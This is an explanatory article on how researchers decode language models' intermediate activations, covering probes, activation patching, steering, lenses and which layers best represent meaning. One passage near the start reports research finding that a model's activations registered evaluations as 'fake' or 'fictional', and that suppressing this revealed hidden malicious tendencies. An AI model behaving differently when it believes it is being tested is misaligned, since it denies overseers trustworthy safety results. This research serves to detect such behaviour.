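# What the Middle Layers of Language Models Represent, and How Their Contents Are Decoded

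## What are intermediate representations, and what does it mean to decode one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It converts each word or word fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers, then changes that vector layer by layer and turns the final version into a score for every word it could produce. The vectors in between are its intermediate representations, also called hidden representations or activations. Decoding one means translating it into something a person can understand, such as a yes-or-no label, a ranked list of words or a descriptive sentence.

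The main reason to decode intermediate representations is that models compute information that does not appear in their output. Sometimes this information includes the right answer. In trials described in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), where a model picked a wrong value from among competing candidates, a simple classifier that saw only the model's last internal vector recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The information can also bear on whether a safety test's results can be trusted. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" surfaced in a model's activations during evaluations of its behaviour, and that suppressing those representations could bring out otherwise hidden malicious tendencies.

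### From a prompt to the next word

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits a prompt such as "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example treats each of the nine words as a single token, though a real model may well split "champagne". The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, the vector for "is" holds little beyond the word's identity.

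We write $h_i^\ell$ for the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The embedding of "champagne", the eighth token, is $h_8^0$, and in a model with 40 layers, $h_9^{20}$ is the activation at the next token, "is", at 50% depth. These vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Researchers use "middle layers" loosely to mean those between the early layers, whose activations stay close to the input words, and the last layers, whose activations are close to the next output word.

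Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and adapting the notation of the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they are:

$$a_i^\ell = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}\big)$$

$$h_i^\ell = a_i^\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(a_i^\ell\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) moves information between positions. For the token "is", the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including "is". The better the match, the larger the weight on that position. The model then adds up the positions' value vectors in proportion to those weights and writes the result into the activation at "is". Several units called attention heads do this in parallel, so one head could fetch information from "capital" while another fetches information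 from "champagne".

The second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues say that models often retrieve stored facts in their MLPs. A link from champagne to France would be one such fact.

Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the activation at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, where what one layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it.

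After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_9^L\big)$$

A capable model gives "Paris" the highest probability. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to get the next one.

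The word "France" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model solves the problem in two steps, from champagne to France and then from France to Paris, its activations should represent France partway through its layers. But the model could instead have learned a direct association between champagne and Paris, which wouldn't require representing France. The output is the same either way, so finding out which method the model used requires examining its activations.

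They can do so only at or after the tokens that supply the relevant information. Attention in these models runs from left to right, so $h_i^\ell$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The activation at "country", the fifth token, can reflect "The capital of the country", but it can't contain anything about champagne at any layer because that word comes later. Only the activations at "champagne" and "is" could contain a trace of France drawn from the champagne clue.

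### Tools for reading and changing activations

The oldest reading tool in common use is the probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input. To look for France, a researcher would collect many prompts of the same kind (the country that makes tequila, the country that built the Taj Mahal), record the activation at the last token of each, and label it with the correct country. A linear probe then has the form

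$$\hat{y} = g\big(W h_i^\ell + b\big)$$

where the researcher fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to the labelled examples, and $g$ (usually softmax) turns the raw scores into a prediction. The language model itself stays as it was. A probe needs labels and finds only what its designer thought to look for. The logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a middle layer, needs no labels. Sparse autoencoders also do without them: such a network learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, and each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to a concept that a person can name.

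With other tools, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the champagne prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on the tequila prompt and replaces the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from Mexico City to Paris, the saved activation carried what the model needed to produce Paris. Patching works trivially at the last layer, where only the unembedding follows, so researchers learn more from how early it works and at which positions.

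Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activation instead of replacing it:

$$\tilde{h}_i^\ell = h_i^\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations from prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average from prompts that do not. Ablation instead removes a direction or feature. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two. The model answers Beijing when asked for the capital of China, but the answer became Abuja when the researchers ablated a group of features that represented China and amplified a group that represented Nigeria.

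### Present, readable, used

Suppose a probe on the middle layers returns "France" for the champagne prompt. Saying that the model is thinking of France would combine three claims: that the activation contains information about France, that the probe is a reliable way to read it, and that the model uses it to produce "Paris". Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

In the weakest sense of "present", almost any information about the prompt is present in an activation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations, token by token,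 by trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded vector. So an activation at "is" in principle identifies the whole prompt, and a powerful enough decoder could work out France from it even if the model had made no progress towards that answer. A claim that information is present is therefore informative about the model only if a simple decoder can read that information without having to work it out itself.

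Probes need controls because a probe can score well by learning the task itself, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels, which a probe can only do by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second also learned the random labels well, so its 97.3% is little evidence of what ELMo represents.

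The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate activations that succeed when patched from activations that fail. Activations from earlier positions in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting an activation as encoding an answer only if the probe's reading reverses when a minimal edit to the text reverses the correct answer. For example, a probe that reads France from a text mentioning "champagne"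 would pass if replacing that word with "tequila" changed its reading to Mexico.

Whether information in an activation is readable depends on the tool as well as the model. To show that it is readable, the tool must be right on examples it was not fitted to and beat a baseline that never sees the activation. For a probe, the baseline can be as simple as always guessing the most common label. Tools that answer in sentences need a more demanding baseline because, as Barez and colleagues warn, such a tool may reconstruct the input text and draw its own conclusions from it. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe a method that decodes an activation by patching it into a different prompt, and they caution that the layers that run after the patch can add information that the activation never held. If a probe has low accuracy, the information may be absent, or the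 probe may be too weak to find it.

Only an intervention can test whether a model uses a property, because use is a matter of cause and effect. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of a property that a probe can read but the model does not use. The researchers studied the final activations of BERT, an older language model that reads a sentence in both directions, just before it predicts words. A linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then erased the property by removing the directions the probe relied on, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this until no linear probe did better than guessing. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.0% before the erasure and 94.2% after. Erasing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in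 the same way cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much erasing it reduced word-prediction accuracy.

Some of the information a model carries but has no use for comes from the word vectors it started with. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present with 83% accuracy, the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the signal came from the initial word vectors. When the researchers started a network of the same design from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell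 to 61%.

An intervention that doesn't change a model's behavior is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the targeted information. The model may hold a second copy elsewhere, or may have finished using the information earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suspect BERT does with phrase boundaries. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a related problem in very small models trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). A probe could read the depth of nesting moderately well, but deleting the depth directions from the residual stream had almost no effect on performance. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. When probe-aligned directions were removed from the queries and keys that determine attention, the attention weight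 on the correct partner collapsed. The directions therefore did take part in the computation, even though deleting them from the residual stream had not revealed it.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues point out that steering can produce the expected answer even when it disturbs several features at once or makes the model use a computation it would not normally use. Even where a direction as a whole affects behaviour, parts of it may have no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features from the overlap flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered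 only to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap between the first two groups narrowed but remained, at 12% against 8.5%.

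## Do middle layers carry more meaning than the first and last layers?

On tests of meaning, such as grouping texts by topic or recognising a paraphrase, activations from a language model's middle layers usually do better than those from its first layers and often better than those from its last. The advantage over the last layers is less certain and depends on the model, which tokens a researcher reads and the method of reading. Studies from 2026 found the best layers anywhere from mid-depth to just before the output.

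Layer studies from around 2019 found a simpler pattern, with word form in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, trained translation models and fitted probes to each layer. Word structure and parts of speech were easiest to read from the lower layers, while word meaning and relations between distant words were easier to read from the higher ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order in BERT on average, but on individual sentences BERT could identify a high-level relation first and use it to determine a word's part of speech. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports much the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, and advises against relying on any single best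 layer because the information for each task is spread over several.

Most people who use language models to represent texts have taken their vectors from the last layer, which would be the best place to read meaning if it simply accumulated with depth.

### A peak near mid-depth

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested that habit in *Layer by Layer*. Their models included BERT; Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token from left to right; and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. They used each layer's activations as text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts, on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In some tasks, a simple classifier sorts texts, for instance by what a bank customer wants. Others involve clustering papers by topic, ranking candidate duplicates of a question, or scoring how similar two sentences are.

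In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports average scores for three small or medium-sized models. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the score from 49.8% to 53.3% for Pythia 410M, from 46.9% to 50.9% for Mamba 130M, and from 64.7% to 66.8% for LLM2Vec 8B, a language model adapted for embedding.

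Part of such a gain comes from picking the best layer after seeing the results. The best of two dozen layers will usually beat one layer fixed in advance, even if the differences between them are noise. This affects the 2025 results less because they also include each layer's average over all 32 tasks, and those averages are highest at intermediate depths too.

### Does compression explain it?

To explain the peak, Skean and colleagues measured three properties of each layer: how compressed its activations are, what path they trace from token to token, and how much they change when the text is slightly altered.

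They measure compression with an entropy. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the activations of a prompt's tokens at one layer, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. In the version they mostly use,

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Each $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. The entropy is zero if all the tokens' vectors are parallel, and $\log 10$ if ten tokens have equally long vectors at right angles to each other. Prompt entropy is this measure computed over the tokens of one prompt. Dataset entropy is computed over many prompts, using one averaged vector for each, and reflects how distinctly a layer separates different texts.

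The geometric measure is curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next. With $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$ and a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} \arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Low curvature means that the vectors follow a smooth path through the text.

To measure invariance, the researchers made corrupted copies of each prompt by splitting words and adding typos. The InfoNCE loss is low when two copies of the same prompt lie closer together than copies of different prompts. LiDAR compares the spread among copies of one prompt with the spread between prompts, and DiME compares correctly matched copies with randomly matched ones. Higher LiDAR and DiME scores should mean a layer is less sensitive to the corruption.

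The proposed explanation is that middle layers balance keeping information against discarding noise. Early layers still carry details of wording that are irrelevant to most tasks. Middle layers have dropped many of those details but kept what distinguishes one text from another, and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Prompt entropy fits this account, as it dips sharply in the middle of Pythia, stays high throughout BERT and changes little across Mamba. Vision models suggest that the training objective matters more than the type of data. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four image models that do not predict patches in sequence, but AIM, which does, had an entropy dip and an accuracy peak in its middle layers.

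The other measures only partly support the explanation. Across the layers of Pythia 410M, task scores were higher where entropy and curvature were lower, as the explanation predicts. But LiDAR and DiME scores were also lower there, which by the researchers' definitions means that the best-performing layers were more sensitive to typos.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the entropy dip more specifically to the first token, usually a marker that opens the text, whose activation vector becomes extremely large in the middle layers. Let $M$ be the squared length of that vector and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. The paper proves that the largest eigenvalue is at least $M$, so its share of the sum of all eigenvalues is at least $M/(M+R)$. If $M$ is a thousand times $R$, one direction accounts for at least 99.9%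 of the total and the entropy is close to zero, however varied the other tokens' vectors are. In Llama 3 8B, removing the first-layer MLP's output at the opening token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of the usual 0.02.

The researchers regard this as the way a model compresses information. It also makes prompt entropy a poor measure of how much irrelevant detail the remaining tokens have lost. They report how the ablation affected entropy, attention and vector length, so it is unclear whether an uncompressed model would produce worse embeddings. The evidence for the peak is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. When they repeated the 32-task test on larger left-to-right models, scores peaked between 25% and 75% depth, 10 to 20% above the early and late layers.

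### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Another way to look for meaning is to check whether two sets of activations agree about which sentences are similar. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, do this with a measure called information imbalance. Take $N$ sentences and two sets of vectors for them, $X$ and $Y$. For each sentence $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$ in $X$, then look up that neighbour's rank by distance from $i$ in $Y$. The imbalance is the average rank, rescaled:

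$$\Delta(X \to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

With 1,000 sentences, the value is 0.002 if every nearest neighbour in $X$ is also the nearest in $Y$, and about 1 if $X$ carries no information about $Y$. The measure is asymmetric, since $X$ may predict $Y$ better than $Y$ predicts $X$.

The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with Llama 3 8B on identical English sentences. The two models' activations predicted each other best at intermediate depths, up to about the halfway point. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's activations predicted Llama's much better than the reverse. However, this imbalance was also very low in the first layers, where the vectors still closely follow the words, so agreement between models can reflect shared wording as well as shared meaning.

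Translations largely remove that shortcut. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-V3's activations for English sentences with those for their translations, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all six languages they paired with English. Shuffling the pairs, so that sentences no longer matched their translations, raised the imbalance to 1 at every layer. Agreement between translations is better evidence of meaning than agreement on identical text, though it doesn't settle whether the model represents concepts independently of language.

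Studies of intrinsic dimension also single out the middle layers. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with its distance to its $2k$-th. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so the $2k$-th neighbour is about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the $k$-th. It is twice as far away in one dimension and about 7% farther in ten.

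They applied this to the last-token activations of 20-token passages in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20, while in OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the words were shuffled, the dimension stayed low throughout the middle layers, so the peak depends on the text making sense. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in six smaller models, with a maximum dimension of about 19 to 22.

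Intrinsic dimension can peak at depths similar to those where prompt entropy dips, because the two measure different things. Prompt entropy measures how spread out the token vectors are within one text, and a single huge vector can dominate it. The intrinsic dimension here measures how the last token's activation varies from text to text. A model could therefore have low entropy within each prompt and still distinguish prompts in many ways. Cheng and colleagues also found that the peak roughly separates layers where probes for syntax and meaning do poorly from later layers where they do fairly well. This suggests where meaning becomes readable, but not that it becomes less readable later.

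Researchers can compare layers by how well they predict human brain activity. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text in an fMRI scanner, a model processes the same text, and researchers fit a linear map from each layer's activations to the recorded brain activity. A layer's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that intermediate layers generally score best. In one of those studies, *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Antonello and Cheng (2024) found that layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also matched brain activity better.

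There are enough exceptions to matter. The review cites work in which LLaMA models peaked in relatively early layers, OPT models peaked about three-quarters of the way up, and the speech model Whisper's score rose steadily with depth. The studies also differ in their recordings, brain regions and methods, so López-Cardona and colleagues treat the result as a qualitative pattern. The pattern fits a broad middle region better than a peak at exactly 50%.

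### When later layers do better

The most direct challenge is *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether activations reflect meaning or shared words. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. For "the red car hit the blue truck", the paraphrase might be "the blue truck was struck by the red car" and the distractor "the blue car hit the red truck". A layer succeeds if its activations for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its activations for the distractor.

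In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, success often dipped around the middle layers when the researchers averaged over tokens, then recovered in the upper layers. The input words were also hardest to identify at 40 to 60% depth, so the middle layers had made the exact words less accessible but had not yet organised the sentences well by meaning. On several types of MTEB task, including classification and retrieval, scores rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. Reranking scores stayed nearly flat, and clustering generally improved with depth.

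These results match Skean and colleagues' finding that the final layer is often not the best choice, but the best layers here are much later than in their study. The choice of models and tasks may explain some of the difference. The 25 to 75% range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report also includes layers on both sides of the dip.

The middle layers don't correspond to the same stage of processing in every kind of model. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, tracked how the main directions of variation shift from layer to layer in 31 models. Their path bent most sharply at 56% depth in embedding models built on bidirectional encoders, at 78% in ordinary language models, and at 89% in embedding models built on left-to-right models. These figures don't show where embeddings are best, but they suggest that the best depth for one architecture may not be the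 best for another.

Prompting can move the useful layers closer to the output. *ReverseEOL* (2026) examines prompts that lead a model to condense a text into the last token's activation. In all three models tested, the last layer was never the best, but the second-to-last was the best or close to it. This is probably because such a prompt makes a summary of the text the natural next word, so predicting that word and representing the text's meaning become nearly the same task.

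Training a model to produce embeddings can make even its final layer the best one to use. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports tests on models that embed both text and images. The tests always took an overall vector from the final layer, but varied which layer supplied the more detailed token vectors. For jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer scored 89.4, more than 2.5 points above any other. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, layer 20 of 28 scored highest, but only 0.06 points above the final layer.

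### Reading one layer, one token, or all of them

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) helps show whether the last layer scores low because it lacks information or because the method used to read it is weak. The paper compares the last layer, the best single layer, a small neural network trained on the last layer, and a trained network that combines all layers. The table gives the results for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types (Banking77, accuracy in %) and for rating the similarity of sentences (STSBenchmark, rank correlation with human ratings × 100).

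| Task and model | Last layer | Best single layer | Network on last layer | Network on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Pythia 410M | 61.2 | 66.7 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Banking77, Gemma 2 2B | 62.2 | 72.3 | 87.5 | 92.6 |
| Banking77, Llama 3 8B | 68.3 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 48.1 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 92.3 |
| STSBenchmark, Pythia 410M | 39.1 | 53.5 | 25.5 | 55.8 |
| STSBenchmark, Gemma 2 2B | 36.8 | 53.0 | 40.7 | 61.6 |
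| STSBenchmark, Llama 3 8B | 45.6 | 56.5 | 48.9 | 63.1 |
| STSBenchmark, Qwen3 8B | 29.3 | 54.2 | 26.4 | 58.7 |

On the banking questions, the last layer contained much of the information it had seemed to lack. For Qwen3 8B, training a network on that layer raised accuracy from 48.1% to 81.4%, well above the best layer without such a network. The comparison includes no network trained on a middle layer, so it doesn't show that the last layer is better than a middle one. On sentence similarity, the same approach helped little or made results worse, and the best single layer still scored clearly higher.

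The network that combines all layers did best in every row. It starts with one averaged vector per layer and lets the layers exchange information through a fixed, sparse set of connections before merging them. According to an analysis of the trained network, all layers contributed about equally to its predictions. So the middle layers may be the most convenient single source, but they may not hold everything useful. Ulanovski and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and left those above 70 billion to future work.

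A layer's score also depends on which tokens researchers use and how they combine them. In a left-to-right model only the last token can draw on the whole text, which is why Cheng and colleagues used it. But Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging over many tokens made translations predict each other much better than using the last token alone, which suggests that a sentence's meaning is spread across its tokens. Averaging was also generally better in the paraphrase tests of Rizwan and colleagues, although the gap was smaller on the harder set. Yet averaging can lose information. When Ulanovski and colleagues gave their combining network every token's vector instead of one average per layer, its accuracy at recognising emotions with Gemma 2 2B rose from 69.6% to 89.7%.

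Neither a good embedding nor a successful probe shows what the model itself uses. The depth where a probe best reads an answer can differ from the depth where the model best produces it. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes did best between 25% and 75% depth and then declined. When they applied the logit lens to each layer, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60% depth and then rose sharply towards the output.

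## What can be read by projecting a middle layer onto the vocabulary?

Projecting a middle layer onto the vocabulary can show words for things a model has computed but not written, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. A tool that does this, called a lens, turns an activation into a score for every token, and the top few tokens serve as a rough description of the activation. The result depends heavily on the lens. From the same layer, one lens may give an intermediate step, another the final answer, and another only fragments of words. The three main lenses all finish by applying the model's unembedding matrix, but each processes the activation differently beforehand.

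### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2. The idea is to treat a middle layer as if it were the last. The final activation is the middle-layer activation plus whatever the later layers add:

$$h_i^L = h_i^\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the total that layer $k$ adds at position $i$. The logit lens drops the sum and unembeds the rest:

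$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^\ell)\big)$$

The function norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding. For the champagne prompt in a 40-layer model, applying the lens to $h_9^{20}$ gives the output the model would produce if its last 20 layers did nothing.

In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the guesses then moved towards the model's final prediction. After "model with 175", for instance, some layers ranked "million" first before the model settled on a comma. (The text actually continued with "billion".)

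Nothing in the network's design guarantees that projecting a middle layer onto the vocabulary will work. A layer could rotate every vector it receives, which would preserve all the information but make the unembedding matrix useless on earlier layers. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. A layer that only adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

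Even in GPT-2, the lens misses information in the model. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's output until the last layers. The earlier layers must have contained some record of the word for the model to copy it, but in a form that the lens did not show at that position.

The assumption that all layers share the same coordinates fails more badly in other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

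They also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged its predictions over many positions and compared the result with the model's average output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, is 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore appear near the top of a logit-lens list because the lens ranks it highly for almost any text.

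### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for these problems by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_i^\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ is needed because the later layers' additions don't average out to zero, as the logit lens implicitly assumes. The matrix $A_\ell$ handles changes of coordinates, since activations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers, in the words of the software's documentation. To fit the two, the researchers ran text through the unchanged model and minimised

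$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_i^\ell)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's own final prediction. Using $p$ as the target, and not the word that actually came next, removes any incentive for the lens to learn facts about text that the model doesn't know. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens across the models tested, and with far less bias. It also transferred between related models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model built from LLaMA 13B, and a lens fitted to LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

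Training a lens to predict the model's output is different from training it to describe the activation. Suppose a middle layer represents France and the model usually goes on to answer Paris. A lens that decodes the France pattern as "Paris" will get a better training score than one that decodes it as "France".

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report observing this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model first identifies the planet Mars and then reaches the answer "red", which the tuned lens ranked first from 38% depth onwards. The tuned lens had a different problem in the first third of the model, where the fitted matrix had almost no effect. When the researchers removed $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the logit lens. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every activation,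 the tuned lens's better predictions at those depths did not come from information about the particular prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

The same paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. The lens measures how a small change to a middle-layer activation would change the activations near the output, and uses the average effect to map from the middle layer to those later activations.

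A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry in $\partial h_j^L/\partial h_i^\ell$ gives the rate at which one number in the final activation at position $j$ changes as one number in the middle-layer activation at position $i$ changes. The J-lens averages these tables over prompts, over positions $i$, and over the current and all later positions $j$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\;j\ge i,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^\ell}\right]$$

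$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_i^\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the middle layer that corresponds to one token.

To compute $J_\ell$, Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. For each prompt, they ran the model forwards once and backwards once for every number in the activation vector. Each backward pass gives the derivatives for all earlier layers and positions together. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Once $J_\ell$ has been computed, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

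The averaging is essential because a concept's effect on any one prompt depends on how the model uses it there. In a question about opposites, strengthening "big" might make "small" more likely. Over a thousand varied prompts, such effects should largely cancel, leaving the tendency of "big" to make the model write "big" at some point. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites a related finding that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The lens therefore depends on a consistent link between a concept and its word, and may miss concepts that the model uses but seldom names, or names in many different ways.

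### A calculation, layer by layer

The clearest example of what the J-lens can show is an arithmetic problem with two intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. They tracked how highly the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the prompt. None of the three appeared in roughly the first third of the model. All three rose in rank together through the early middle layers, then reached the top rank one after another.

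| Value | Step | Where it reaches the top of the J-lens list | Where changing it flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | about 71% depth | around 71% depth |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | about 79% depth | around 79% depth |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | final layers | last few layers |

The last column comes from a steering experiment that did not use the lens. To replace 21 with, say, 30, the researchers took the average activation for first steps that give 30, subtracted the average for those that give 21, and added the difference at a single layer. If the model uses the value at that layer, its answer should change to 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. For the first step, steering changed the answer at around 71% depth but had no effect much earlier or later. Presumably the model had not yet computed 21 in the earlier layers and had already used it by the later ones.

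The match between the two columns is good evidence that the lens found the right values at roughly the right depths. The depths are coarse because the paper reports 25 evenly spaced layers, so 71% and 79% are only two samples apart. The steps also overlap, since 49 was already rising before 42 reached the top.

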